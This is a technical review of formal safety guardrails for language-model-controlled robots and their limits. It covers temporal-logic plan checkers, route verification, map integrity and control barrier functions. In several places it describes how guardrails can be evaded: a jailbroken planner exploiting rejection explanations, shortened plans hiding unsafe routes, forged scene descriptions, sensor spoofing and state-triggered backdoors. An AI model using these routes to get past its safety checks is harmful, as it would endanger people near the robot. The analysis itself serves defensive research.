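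RoboGuard uses the Spot library to turn its combined constraints into one automaton. Checking a plan then takes one lookup per step. Building the automaton can take a lot of computation, because in the worst case its number of states grows exponentially with the length of the formula, but RoboGuard's constraints are simple and should produce small automata.

### What RoboGuard's theorem guarantees

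RoboGuard's second stage receives the specification φ_safe and the plan that the planner proposed. The algorithm that Ravichandran and colleagues print for it has four parts:

1. Translate the plan into a formula, φ_proposed, and then into a sequence of steps w₁, w₂, …, w_T.
2. Build an automaton from φ_safe.
3. Starting from the initial state, apply q ← δ(q, wᵢ) to each step in turn.
4. If the last state is in F, return φ_proposed. Otherwise return φ_safe.

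Their Theorem III.2 states that this module "will always provide a safe control plan, as determined by the safety specifications", whatever the planner proposes. The guarantee therefore covers compliance with the formulas the specification writer wrote. If the writer leaves out a constraint, the theorem still holds even if the robot does what that constraint should have prevented. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the specifications.

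The theorem also guarantees a plan, but when the check fails, the printed algorithm returns φ_safe, a list of constraints. The constraints specify where the robot must not go, but not what it should do next. A robot that stands still satisfies every constraint in the published runs. On this reading, the theorem is almost true by definition, because the output is either a plan that passed the check or the specification itself. The theorem also requires φ_safe to be free of contradictions.

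Ravichandran and colleagues describe the module as following the proposed plan as closely as the constraints allow. The printed algorithm is cruder and rejects all ten steps of a plan if one is forbidden. It simplifies a method by Tumova and colleagues for planning under conflicting specifications, which handles many specifications ranked by priority. A program that searched for the closest permitted plan could drop the forbidden step and keep the rest, although the remaining steps might make no sense. RoboGuard already records where a plan goes wrong, and in some of the attack tests the attacker received a separate verdict on each action.

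The printed algorithm also has a weakness when the robot replans, because it starts every check from the initial state and reads only the new plan. For example, the rule ¬goto(ward) U goto(wash_station) forbids entering the ward before visiting the wash station. The algorithm would reject the new plan goto(ward) even if the robot had visited the wash station during its previous plan. Saving the automaton's state between plans would not be enough, because RoboGuard writes new constraints when the map changes and the saved state would belong to the old automaton. The guardrail would have to keep a log of executed actions and run it through each new automaton before checking the next plan.

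The proof relies on a claim that both formulas are "definitionally finite and thus co-safe". A formula is co-safe if every trace that satisfies it has a finite beginning that guarantees the formula is satisfied, whatever happens afterwards. F goto(yard) is co-safe because it stays satisfied once the robot has set off for the yard. G ¬goto(basement) is not co-safe over infinite traces, because a robot that has avoided the basement for a hundred steps may still go there next.

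The claim works only if "always" means "at every step until the plan ends". The guarantee then covers only that plan, and every later plan needs its own check. The automaton also has to match this reading. RoboGuard builds a Büchi automaton, which is designed for endless traces and accepts those that pass through accepting states infinitely often. If a run can visit a state only once, marking that state as accepting or not doesn't change which endless traces the automaton accepts. But RoboGuard looks only at the state in which a finite plan ends, so this arbitrary marking could decide whether the plan passes. This shouldn't affect the simple bans and the "leave eventually" rule in the published runs, but it could affect formulas that use "next".

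### Asking the planner to try again

Safety Chip checks one action at a time and lets the planner try again if an action fails the check. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a designer writes the constraints in English, a language model translates them into LTL, and an expert verifies each formula before the robot starts. The propositions describe the state of the world, for example agent_at(bedroom) or is_grabbed(book), so constraints can refer to the robot's position, whereas RoboGuard describes only actions.

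When the planner proposes an action, the monitor works out which propositions would change and advances the automaton. It allows the action if the new state still has a path to an accepting state. It allows the planner to stop only if the current state is accepting. The monitor therefore allows the unfinished plan goto(corridor), goto(exit), because the robot can still continue to the yard, and intervenes only if the planner tries to stop at the exit.

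When the automaton rejects an action as unsafe, a language model receives the constraints, the action and the truth values before and after it, and writes a short explanation. The system adds this to the planner's prompt, and the planner proposes another action. The explanation comes after the rejection, so a poor one may waste an attempt but cannot let the unsafe action through.

Yang and colleagues give an example in which a robot has to deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten constraints. The planner first proposed walking to the bedside table, which one constraint forbids until the robot has visited the bookshelf. It then tried to pick up the book, but another constraint requires turning on the coffee machine first. After shelving the book it tried to stop, and the monitor blocked this because the robot still had to put the mail on the office table and visit the television. It did both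 and tried to stop again, but because it had passed through the hallway, it also had to visit the statue. The rules are artificial, but the example shows why a monitor has to check the decision to stop as well as each movement.

The main tests used 20 simulated household tasks with one to five constraints each, and GPT-4 as the language model throughout. One set of constraints concerned only the order of visiting rooms, while the other also involved objects. A smaller test used a Spot robot with two tasks and up to ten constraints. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed, then the share that broke no constraint:

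| System | Rooms only | Rooms and objects | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner unaware of the constraints | 90% / 38% | 94% / 30% | not tested |
| Planner with constraints in its prompt | 100% / 56% | 100% / 56% | 98% / 34% |
| Safety Chip, formulas not verified | 76% / 84% | 88% / 94% | not tested |
| Safety Chip, formulas verified by experts | 98% / 100% | 98% / 100% | 98% / 100% |

The 100% safety rates follow almost directly from the design. The researchers count a run as unsafe if it enters a state that the automaton forbids, and the monitor is designed to prevent that. In simulation, the monitor also had exact information about the world. The 98% completion rate is more informative because it shows that the planner could usually find another way to complete the task. Yang and colleagues made this easier by choosing constraints that every task could satisfy and by including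 a worked example of the correct actions in the prompt.

RoboGuard is closer to the row without expert verification, since nobody verifies its constraints. Mistranslated constraints lowered both safety and task completion. In three further tests, the constraints contradicted the task. Safety Chip aborted without entering an unsafe state, while the planners that were merely given the constraints carried on.

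These are 2023 results, and planners have improved since. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated current models and found that 89.9% of GPT-5.5's plans for long household tasks had no safety violations when the prompt stated the rules in LTL. The tasks differ, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 56% for GPT-4, but it suggests that a monitor now has fewer violations to catch. About one plan in ten still had a violation, which is far too many for a robot working near people.

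### Explaining what was wrong

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, measured how much the explanation itself contributes. Their system, VIRF, replaces LTL with OWL 2, a language for writing facts and rules from which a program can draw conclusions. An expert approves the rules in advance. The verifier then simulates each step of a plan and returns one of three verdicts:

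- If the plan is safe, the robot may carry it out.
- If the plan is unsafe, the planner receives a report that traces the violation from the action through the facts to the rule. The report might explain that the microwave is on and the pot is metal, so the pot could cause sparks. The planner then revises its plan.
- If the verifier lacks a fact that it needs, the system asks the user and checks again.

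The third verdict matters because OWL 2 treats a missing fact as unknown. If the scene description doesn't include the pot's material, VIRF does not assume that the pot is safe to heat. RoboGuard's automaton has no such verdict.

Wu and colleagues tested VIRF on SafeAgentBench, a set of safe and unsafe household tasks, and compared it with planners that received some of the same information:

| System | Hazardous plans | Tasks completed | Safe tasks refused |
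|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 11.9% | 56.8% | 16.5% |
| Planner with all the rules in its prompt | 0.9% | 70.5% | 21.4% |
| VIRF, rejecting without explanation | 0.0% | 63.4% | 33.0% |
| Step-by-step planner with the diagnostic report | 0.0% | 76.8% | 14.4% |
| VIRF, rejecting with explanation | 0.0% | 77.3% | 20.2% |

Without an explanation, the planner often gave up on tasks it could have done safely, and it completed fewer of them than a planner that only had the rules in its prompt. Explanations raised completion from 63.4% to 77.3% and kept hazardous plans at zero. The planner that received the report without VIRF's repeated checking did almost as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from the report's content. This is consistent with VIRF needing only 1.1 rounds of correction on average.

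The 0% figure depends on the rules Wu and colleagues collected. When VIRF used only the rules drafted from safety documents, 11.0% of its plans were hazardous, and with only the manually written rules, 1.0% were. With Qwen-72B, a weaker planner, the full system still produced hazardous plans in 1.3% of cases, so the rules did not cover every hazard in the benchmark and the 0% figure also depended on the planner. VIRF also worked from scene descriptions that people had verified by hand, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have.

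An attacker may jailbreak the planner, which means crafting an instruction that makes it do what its training tells it to refuse. A jailbroken planner could use each explanation of a rejection to look for a plan that the rules miss. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues test this risk. Their planners make mistakes but are not jailbroken. RoboGuard was somewhat easier to defeat when the attacker could read its constraints. A guardrail could give detailed reasons to the operator and shorter ones to the planner, but Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the planner would then complete fewer tasks.

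### Blocking one action or inserting another

*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guardrail that checks each action twice, looking ahead at its immediate consequences and back at recent steps. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, writes the checks as short logical conditions, called predicates, and a Python interpreter runs them.

To look ahead, the model lists the visible objects and their relevant properties, such as whether they are sharp, and retrieves similar cases from a memory of past situations. It then writes predicates for the proposed action, such as one requiring that the robot is not holding a knife, a fork or a hammer. If any predicate indicates danger, the guardrail blocks the action.

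To look back, the model reads the instruction at the start of the task and lists requirements about order, which take three forms:

- A prerequisite requires one action before another, such as taking the fork out of the microwave before turning it on.
- An obligation requires a follow-up within a set number of steps, such as turning off the stove within two steps of turning it on.
- An adjacency requirement makes the follow-up the very next action.

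When the robot breaks one of these requirements, the guardrail inserts the missing action and then returns the robot to its original plan. The limit on the number of steps acts as a kind of deadline, which RoboGuard's exit formula lacks. It doesn't limit the time, though, since a single step may take ten seconds or ten minutes.

The tests of RoboSafe used SafeAgentBench and three planners built on GPT-4o. Without a guardrail, the planners carried out 84.11% of the unsafe instructions on average, and RoboSafe reduced this to 4.78%. On safe instructions, completion fell from about 96% to 89%. On the hardest set, long tasks with requirements about order, the share of safe plans rose from 10.00% to 36.67%, so nearly two in three plans still broke a requirement or failed in some other way. Inserting a missing action helps only if the model identified the requirement when it read the instruction.

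This dependence on the instruction is also a security weakness. The paper attributes RoboSafe's resistance to jailbreaks to its reasoning from observations and past actions, which the attacker's prompt doesn't change. But the requirements about order come from the user's instruction, which also helps to select cases from memory. RoboGuard withholds the user's words from its specification writer to prevent attacks through the instruction. RoboSafe's memory could also accumulate mistakes, because it stores new predicates that run without an error, even if they express the wrong rule.

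### Leaving the check to a language model

In Safety Chip, VIRF and RoboSafe, a program makes the final decision, even if a language model wrote some of the rules. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2025), in *SafePlan*, use formal logic mainly to structure a language model's reasoning. Their system first breaks an instruction into its actions, the people or things involved, the resources and the location. The model then assesses it at three levels:

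- The societal level covers laws and protected groups.
- The organisational level covers workplace policies and people's roles.
- The individual level covers harm to a particular person, including allergies and what that person is able to do.

At each level the model labels the instruction forbidden or permissible. The researchers write the criteria as logical formulas, such as one that forbids any action that would harm the recipient. But these formulas are part of the prompt, so the model both decides whether the action would harm the recipient and applies the formula. If it finds no reason to forbid the instruction, it labels it permissible by default, whereas AuthGuard-R refuses anything the operator has not authorised.

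Instructions that pass go to another language-model stage, which writes conditions that the task must meet. For example, before picking up an object, the robot must be at the object's location, must not already be holding it and must have the skill to pick things up. These conditions guide the model that writes the robot's code, and the stage that wrote them then compares the finished code with them. Obi and colleagues write their conditions in LTL but deliberately avoid full model checking, so they do not run an automaton on the result.

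This approach can catch dangers that a list of banned places would miss, such as an instruction to pass a cup of hot water to a two-year-old. Handing over a cup is usually harmless, so a formula would need propositions for the water's temperature and the recipient's age to rule this out. Obi and colleagues report that SafePlan reduced the acceptance of harmful instructions by 90.5% on a benchmark of 621 instructions paired with scene descriptions. That figure measures how often a model accepts instructions and, unlike RoboGuard's theorem, gives no guarantee about the next one. The checker also reads the user's text, so an attacker can try to influence its decision directly.

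Zhan and colleagues compare a language-model judge with a formal check more directly. They gave Claude Opus 4.7, acting as a planner, feedback from one or the other and let it revise its plan up to three times. Both kinds of feedback improved task success by 11 to 12 percentage points. Safety rose by 10.8 points with feedback from the formal check and by 5.2 points with feedback from the judge, a second Claude Opus 4.7.

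The judge's errors explain the difference. It labelled 95% of the safe runs correctly but mislabelled nearly 83% of the unsafe ones, either calling them safe or attributing the problem to the wrong part. In one case, a metal object was in the microwave before the task began. The judge did not detect it in any of the three rounds, whereas the formal feedback led the planner to remove it in the second. The comparison probably favours the formal check, because the correct labels appear to follow the same formulas that it enforces. Even so, the judge's high score on safe runs shows that a checker that rarely flags problems can look accurate when most plans are harmless.

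### When the plan omits the route

A formal check can also pass a dangerous plan because the plan leaves out some of what the robot will do. For example, RoboGuard accepts goto(lab) even if the route to the lab crosses a construction area that RoboGuard's rules ban. Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *GARV*, tested how often this happens and built a checker that takes the route into account.

Their checker, GARV, needs a description of what each action may involve, which they call an action contract. The contract for goto(lab) contains the routes that the navigation software might take from the robot's current position. The contract for inspecting an object includes the drive to the place from which the robot can reach it. The checker then explores combinations of the robot's place on the map, the state of the safety automaton and the current step of the plan. There are at most |V| · |Q|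 · (m + 1) combinations for a map with |V| places, an automaton with |Q| states and a plan with m steps.

GARV certifies the plan if no combination the robot can reach breaks a rule. Otherwise it returns a route that breaks one. When the navigation software can follow a prescribed route, GARV also searches for the shortest safe route that visits the same destinations.

Das and colleagues first constructed 28 test cases. In 12 of them, the route crossed a forbidden area that the plan did not mention. The ordinary check accepted all 12 plans, while the expanded check rejected them. Both checks gave the expected verdict on the other 16. The results show that the problem can occur, but not how often, because the researchers designed the cases to include it.

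They then ran the unmodified RoboGuard checker on 14 plans from its usual planner, SPINE. RoboGuard wrote the correct ban on the construction area every time, but it still accepted two plans whose routes crossed the area. It blocked two others because the planner had listed the construction area as a separate stop. A route through the same area can therefore pass or fail depending on how much detail the planner includes, and a compromised planner could presumably exploit this by writing shorter plans.

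RoboGuard's checker gave no verdict in five of the 14 cases, all of which involved inspecting an object. SPINE supplied both an object and a question for these inspections, but the checker expected a single value. Das and colleagues leave these cases out of the safety results. The errors would matter to an operator, because a guardrail that allows actions after an error would let the robot act unchecked, and one that blocks them would stop ordinary inspections.

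Checking only the route the software is expected to choose is not always enough. In one of GARV's designed cases, two routes are equally short but only one is safe. GARV refuses to certify the plan because the robot might take the unsafe one. In another case, the robot may enter an area only after visiting a checkpoint, so the checker has to remember where the robot has been.

A simple ban is easier to enforce by deleting the forbidden place from the map. Das and colleagues generated 30 maps with a forbidden place on the shortest route and searched each under three limits on detour length. GARV found a safe route in 72 of the 90 searches. An ordinary shortest-path search, run with the forbidden place deleted, gave the same answer in all 90. A designer who controls the navigation software could therefore enforce RoboGuard's bans by removing those places from the robot's map. GARV is more useful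 for rules about order, and for robots whose routes the guardrail cannot control.

Its certificate, like RoboGuard's theorem, holds only under stated assumptions. The map must be correct, and the contract must include every route the software could take. Das and colleagues worked with fixed maps and did not run a physical robot.

Plans also omit more than routes. Zhan and colleagues checked written plans, then checked what happened when a simulated robot carried out actions generated by the same models. They found hazards that a list of actions would not reveal, such as a lit candle placed close to paper or a phone put down where it could get wet. GPT-5.5 produced safe plans in 89.9% of cases but safe executions in only 67.3%. The two figures come from different simulators and sets of tasks, so execution may not explain the whole gap. It probably explains part of it, because the models sometimes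 supplied coordinates that sent the robot along unsafe paths, and the software that moved the robot had no safety check.

Plans can also vary from one attempt to the next, so Zhan and colleagues ran each task five times and merged the runs into a tree that branches wherever they differ. They then checked the tree with computation tree logic, an extension of temporal logic that can state that a rule holds on every branch. This finds dangers that a single run would miss, but not those that appear in none of the five runs.

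### How long the check takes

Reported times vary by a factor of more than ten thousand, mostly because they measure different things:

| System | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard, measured by Das and colleagues | Running a plan through the finished automaton | 0.54 ms, or 0.69 ms with the route included |
| GARV | Checking all permitted routes on a map of 100 places | 0.36 to 1.99 ms |
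| RoboSafe | Checking and carrying out an action | 0.15 s, against 0.13 s without a guardrail |
| VIRF | Planning and verification | 25.5 s, against 15.2 s for the planner alone |

Running the automaton takes almost no time, but RoboGuard's timing figure leaves out the language model that writes the constraints. Each new set of constraints uses one query and about 4,300 tokens, which probably takes seconds. RoboSafe's extra 0.02 seconds also seems too short to include a call to a vision-language model, so it probably covers only running the predicates.

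VIRF is slow partly because its logical reasoner needs much more computation than an automaton. Wu and colleagues check a plan's steps in parallel to save time, and they intend VIRF for planning before the robot moves. A 25-second wait may be acceptable before a robot sets out to deliver medicine, but it is far too long if someone steps into the corridor during the trip.

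## Keeping the robot's picture of the world correct

A plan checker tests a plan against constraints that come from the robot's world model, so its approval means little if that model is wrong. Ravichandran and colleagues list this as a limitation of RoboGuard. They warn that a severely compromised world model would cause safety failures, and that preventing them requires separate safeguards for perception.

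### A person missing from the map

The trial in which an attacker told a physical robot to run into someone shows how RoboGuard depends on the robot's map. The robot was a small wheeled vehicle with a depth camera and a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Its mapping software added areas it could drive through to the map as regions, and an object detector added objects, including people. Nobody was on the map at first, so RoboGuard had no constraint to enforce. It stopped the robot only after the detector had recognised the person and the specification writer had written a new constraint. If these two steps take three seconds, a robot driving at one metre per second covers three metres before the constraint exists.

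A wrong map can also make a correct formula useless. In the published office scene, one of the people stands in a region called ground_21, so the specification writer should produce G ¬goto(ground_21). The table gives illustrations, not test results, of what would probably happen if the map contained a mistake.

| Mistake in the map | Constraint that follows | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses the person at ground_21 | No ban on ground_21 | The robot may drive at the person |
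| The map places the person in the next region | A ban on the next region | The occupied region stays open and an empty one closes |
| The exit has a generic name, such as ground_7 | Probably none, because RoboGuard's prompt tells the writer to infer little from generic names | The robot may stop in the exit |
| A store cupboard has the name exit_1 | The robot must leave the cupboard after going there | The real exit has no protection |
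| The detector mistakes a coat stand for a person | A ban on the region with the coat stand | The robot refuses safe errands there |

In every row the formula correctly expresses the rule for the scene on the map, so no check on the formulas would find a fault. The planner uses the same map, so it would not detect the mistake either.

RoboGuard's main results provide little evidence about such mistakes. For the simulations, Ravichandran and colleagues took maps that the robot had built earlier and added or removed objects and regions. The edited map defined the scene, so it could not be wrong. On the physical robot, which built its map from live sensors, none of 35 harmful requests succeeded with RoboGuard in place. But if each request depended on detecting one person, a detector that misses one person in a hundred would have only about a 30% chance of missing anyone in 35 requests.

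In the experiments in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), every harmful plan that passed RoboGuard did so because of an incorrect formula. This doesn't show that wrong maps are rare, because the guardrail may have received accurate descriptions of the scene.

### Detection errors, manipulated sensors and altered records

A map can be wrong because the detector made an ordinary error, because someone manipulated the sensors or the scene, or because someone altered the stored record. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, separates these causes. A robot can hit an obstacle because its camera missed it in poor light or because someone placed a pattern that hid it, and the two cases call for different defences.

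Learned models can invent objects or underestimate the risk of a collision even on ordinary inputs, according to another survey, *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). An attacker who can find the situations that cause these errors can exploit them without tampering with anything.

Manipulating a robot's sensors usually requires physical access to its surroundings. Researchers have changed what a self-driving system detects by aiming lasers at its LiDAR. Others have tested sensor interference, in simulation and on a real robot, against vision-language-action models (VLAs), which map camera images and instructions directly to motor commands. Liu, Chen and colleagues report that small changes to an image can cause much larger errors in a VLA's actions than one would expect from the usual perception scores. Physical attacks are harder than digital ones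 because they have to keep working as the robot moves and the lighting changes. Liu, Guo and colleagues find that real-world testing still lags behind digital testing.

An attacker can also add a real sign to the scene, like the notice that diverted the hospital robot, without tampering with the sensors. A more accurate camera would not help, because the camera already reads the sign correctly.

Altering the stored record requires access to the robot's software or messages. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) presents an attack on the text that describes the scene to the planner, such as where objects are and whether the last action succeeded. The attacker leaves the user's instruction and the camera image unchanged. The attack runs in a closed loop, so the robot's actions affect what it observes next. The false description has to lead to a plan the robot can carry out, with objects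 that exist and places it can reach. A careless forgery might therefore fail even without a defence, but one that fits the rest of the scene is harder to detect.

In other experiments, researchers attacked the messages that robot programs exchange. RIPA, which Liu, Guo and colleagues cover in their survey, inserted false content through camera text, speech recognition and LiDAR-derived state on an experimental system running ROS 2, a widely used robot software framework. Studies of ROS 2 itself found that its keys and configuration can remain vulnerable even with its security features switched on. These were studies of robot software in general, not of the map that a guardrail relies on.

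RoboGuard hides the user's words from its specification writer, but this gives no protection against a false map, because the map is the writer's only source of information about the scene. The planner can also use its inspect function to ask a vision-language model a question in its own words, and the answer can update the map. A jailbroken planner could perhaps ask a leading question to get a false description recorded. Ravichandran and colleagues gave some of their attackers read access to the map, but do not report that any altered it.

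### Forecasting the result of an action

Some safety checkers use a predictive world model, a learned network that forecasts what will happen if the robot takes a given action. The controlling model proposes a short series of actions, and the checker estimates the current state and forecasts the next few seconds. For H steps, the forecast is

x̂ₜ₊₁, …, x̂ₜ₊H = W(sₜ, aₜ, …, aₜ₊H₋₁),

where sₜ is the estimated current state, the a terms are the proposed actions and W is the network. In a simple version, a cost function c scores the danger of each predicted state, and the checker approves the actions only if every score is at or below a limit τ:

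c(x̂ₜ₊ₖ) ≤ τ for every k from 1 to H.

Forecasting can catch dangers that a list of banned regions would miss, such as a robot moving too fast to stop before a wall. But the forecast starts from sₜ, the robot's current picture of the world, so an error there affects every later step. Suppose a robot moves at half a metre per second towards a glass door 1.2 metres away. If sₜ includes the door, a three-second forecast predicts a collision after 2.4 seconds, and the checker rejects the movement. If the door is missing, the network predicts that the robot will travel 1.5 metres without a collision, and the checker approves. A longer forecast or a more accurate network would not help, because neither would add the door to sₜ.

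Liu, Chen and colleagues describe a similar but hypothetical case. An attacker places a sticker near a glass door, and a VLA controlling a mobile robot with an arm proposes moving towards its target. The sticker corrupts the checker's view of the scene, so the checker predicts no obstacle for the next three seconds and approves a path that runs into the door. They cite earlier experiments in which physical patterns misled vision systems and VLAs, but do not report a trial in which a predictive safety checker approved such a movement.

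The starting state is one of several parts on which the checker depends:

| Part | How it can cause a false approval |
|---|---|
| Starting state | An obstacle is missing, so the forecast omits it too |
| Learned physics | The network underestimates how far the robot will slide on a wet floor |
| Safety rules | Text in the scene changes which outcomes the checker treats as unsafe |
| Confidence estimate | The network is confident in a situation unlike any in its training data |

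RoboGuard's automaton also depends on the map and the rules, but not on learned physics or a confidence estimate. Its final check therefore has fewer ways to fail, although it cannot assess speed or slipping.

Some attacks target forecasts directly. PhysCond-WMA attacks a predictive model for driving by changing the map data and object positions it receives. In simulation, the forecasts still looked plausible but contained errors that mattered for planning. BadWAM attacks models that produce a forecast and an action together. The forecasts can look normal while the actions are wrong, so a checker that inspects only the controlling model's own forecast could approve a harmful action. A separate checker should make its own forecast from the commands the robot is about to execute.

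*PerceptTwin* (2026) reconstructs the scene from the robot's perception and tests the plan there before the robot moves. A judge reviews the plan and returns feedback to the planner. In a task that involved slicing an onion and a pepper, the judge stepped in seven times to prevent unsafe handling of a knife near a person. If the reconstruction had left out the person, the judge would have had less reason to object. The study also counts unsafe plans by the judge's verdicts, so the counts don't show how often the judge was right.

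Liu, Chen and colleagues found no public benchmark that measures how often a checker wrongly predicts safety. Measuring this requires a record of the predicted risk, the checker's decision and what happened afterwards. The error rate also depends on whether it is calculated as a share of approved actions or of unsafe ones. Suppose a robot proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are unsafe, and the checker approves all 980 safe ones and five unsafe ones. Only about 0.5% of the approved actions are unsafe, but the checker missed 25% of the unsafe ones. A developer could truthfully report only the smaller figure, so a useful benchmark would publish both.

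### How much research covers the world model

Liu, Guo and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences published up to 15 August 2026, and noted which parts of a robot system each covered. Four attack records (6.9%) and eight defence records (13.1%) covered the world state, which includes the map, the robot's estimate of its own position and the readings from its joints. By comparison, 29 attack records covered cameras and other sensors.

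Of the four attacks, RIPA and PhysCond-WMA supply false information about the scene. BALD and State Backdoor use the state mainly to trigger a hidden behaviour that someone planted during training. The state can be accurate when this happens, so checking the map would not stop these two attacks.

The count of eight defences overstates how well the map is protected. RoboGuard and RoboSafe use information about the scene to judge plans, and Safe-VLN uses a record of occupied space to avoid collisions. Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest that such systems protect the state indirectly, but RoboGuard cannot detect that its map is wrong. The survey observes that researchers more often use the state to make safety decisions than study how attackers could corrupt it. The clearest exception among the eight, a filter built against RIPA, screens several channels for injected content.

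Liu, Guo and colleagues note that these counts measure researchers' attention, not how often attacks happen or how dangerous they are. They also caution that assigning a study to several parts of a system involves judgement. There are so few records that adding the attack in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, which is not among the 58, would raise the share from 6.9% to 8.5%.

### Requiring sensors to agree

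A robot can guard against a wrong map by comparing several sensors before recording anything. Liu, Chen and colleagues recommend comparing cameras, LiDAR, satellite positioning, motion sensors, the map and the robot's own joint readings. They cite SAVIOR, a defence for autonomous vehicles that uses physical relationships between readings. For example, if satellite positioning shows a vehicle jumping ten metres sideways while its motion sensors register no acceleration, one of them must be wrong.

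RoboGuard's test robot had a camera and a LiDAR, but its object nodes came from a single detector. A designer could add a rule that a region counts as empty only if both sensors find it empty. If each sensor misses 5% of people and the misses are independent, both miss the same person 0.25% of the time. If the misses always have the same cause, such as a shelf that hides the person from both sensors, the rate stays at 5%.

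The rule also increases false alarms. If each sensor independently reports a person in 2% of empty regions, the robot will treat about 4% of them as occupied. A designer has to measure both false alarms and missed people in the building where the robot will work. The rule also helps an attacker who wants to stop the robot, because a false signal to either sensor is enough.

### Recording where each fact came from

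Comparing sensors doesn't help if someone later edits the map built from their data. Liu, Guo and colleagues propose labelling each piece of information with its source, the time, evidence that nobody has changed it, and what it may influence. A guardrail could then reject a map entry that did not come from the mapping software. It could also let a sign in the corridor inform the map but not change a safety rule.

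AuthGuard-R, the guardrail that checks each action against a signed mission, already uses source labels to stop a printed notice from changing a delivery. Those labels protect the robot's instructions, but its map would need similar labels on facts. For teams of robots, the survey lists the CPV Gate, which checks the source of another robot's claim and looks for independent evidence before accepting it. It was tested in simulation.

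Labels are most useful against forged entries and messages, but they cannot show that a fact is true. If the detector mistakes a person for a coat stand, the entry is wrong even though its source and time are correct. Labels also don't help when someone points a laser at a genuine sensor. Comparing sensors is most useful against errors and interference that affect one sensor.

### Acting on uncertainty

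A robot can also slow down, look again or ask for help when its information is uncertain. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning and safety, a system called KnowNo acts if only one candidate action remains and asks a person if several remain. KnowNo's statistical guarantee does not certify physical safety, and developers have to revalidate it when conditions change.

A guardrail can apply an uncertainty threshold when a detector is 40% sure it has found a person, but not when the detector misses the person entirely, because there is then no confidence score to check. The guardrail therefore also needs a measure of confidence for each region, based for example on whether the camera has had a clear view of it and how long ago.

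The guardrail must then treat "unknown" differently from "empty". The route checker from Das and colleagues does something similar with movements. If it lacks information about what a movement involves, it leaves the case unresolved unless the description of the robot's actions already covers the possibility. VIRF, which reasons over household safety facts, asks the user when a fact it needs is missing. RoboGuard, by contrast, treats a region with no recorded hazards as permitted. That is necessary to some extent, since a robot barred from every unexplored region could never build its map. A compromise would be to let the robot enter unknown regions slowly and only to explore.

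### Refusing to act on old data

Even a correct map goes out of date. *ERRAND* (2026) offers a way to calculate how quickly, although it concerns the stored knowledge of software agents and not robots. In its model, a fact changes at rate λ and changes back at rate μ. If the record was correct at time 0 and nobody has checked it since, the probability that it is now wrong works out as

q(t) = λ/(λ + μ) · (1 − e^(−(λ + μ)t)).

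Suppose a fire door stays closed for nine hours on average and then open for one. After the robot records it as closed, the chance that the record is wrong reaches 5% in about 37 minutes. If a corridor stays empty for five minutes on average and then occupied for one, the chance that a record of it as empty is wrong reaches 5% in about 18 seconds. A single expiry time for the whole map would therefore be too long for people or needlessly short for doors.

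ERRAND's model also assumes that an agent checks facts mainly when its work happens to bring it to them. A robot that patrols only the east wing would have increasingly outdated information about the west wing and would not discover the changes until someone sent it there.

*PonderPounce* (2026) provides a measured effect of telling a robot controller how old its information is. In this system, a large multimodal model supplies context to a faster controller. The same trained system attempted the tasks in a benchmark called RoboMME under three conditions:

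| Context given to the controller | Age given to the controller | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to date | 0.3 seconds | 60.83% |
| Old | True age | 22.42% |
| Old | 0.3 seconds, which is false | 1.83% |

Giving the controller the true age of its context raised success by about 20 percentage points, but using up-to-date context raised it by another 38, so an age label only partly made up for old data. The experiment measured task completion, not safety. Its controller also takes the age as an input, whereas a guardrail that receives a map as text may not make good use of a time written beside each entry.

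A language model may not notice when its information is out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests text-based agents on 400 scenarios in which a new observation makes an old memory invalid without contradicting it directly. Language models often accepted outdated assumptions in a user's question, and had difficulty recognising when one change should invalidate related memories. This suggests that an ordinary program should enforce the time limit on the robot's information, as AuthGuard-R does when it rejects an action based on out-of-date information about the robot's state. A program can compare a timestamp with a limit every time, though someone still has to choose the limit.

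The scene can also change between the approval and the action, so fresh data at the time of the check is not enough. A corridor may be empty when the guardrail approves goto(corridor) and occupied ten seconds later. *Approved Too Late* (2026) examines this problem in software that adjusts itself while running, where a language model judges each proposed change. *Physical AI* recommends shorter plans and checks at each step, which reduce the time each approval must stay valid. A guardrail could also recheck the map just before each action starts.

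None of this covers someone who steps out while the robot is driving. Protecting that person requires a program that limits the motor commands. Some of these programs use control barrier functions, which can allow for errors in a measured position but not for a person no sensor has detected.

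## Limiting motion with control barrier functions

Developers put a safety filter between the controlling model and the motors to protect someone who steps in front of a moving robot. The filter checks each motor command before the robot carries it out and changes it as little as possible to keep the robot safe. Many safety filters use a control barrier function (CBF), a function of the robot's state that is negative when the state is unsafe and zero or positive otherwise. The filter checks only the movement, so the same limit applies whether the model is sound, mistaken or jailbroken. Most recent tests use these filters on robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models (VLAs) and cover ordinary mistakes, not attacks.

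### A speed limit that tightens with distance

For avoiding collisions, the simplest CBF is the distance to the obstacle minus a margin:

h(x) = d(x) − m,

where x is the robot's state, d is the distance and m is the margin. The filter has to stop h from falling below zero, and it does this by limiting how fast h may fall:

ḣ(x) ≥ −α h(x).

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. When h is large, the robot may close the gap quickly. The permitted rate shrinks with h, and at h = 0 the robot may not come any closer. If h falls at exactly the permitted rate, it follows h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero without reaching it. A robot that starts outside the margin therefore stays outside.

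If the obstacle stands still, the condition becomes a cap on the approach speed v:

v ≤ α(d − m).

Suppose α is 2 per second, the margin is 0.10 m, and the controlling model keeps proposing to approach at 0.6 m/s.

| Distance | h | Highest approach speed | Effect on the proposed 0.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m | 0.40 m | 0.8 m/s | None |
| 0.30 m | 0.20 m | 0.4 m/s | Cut to 0.4 m/s |
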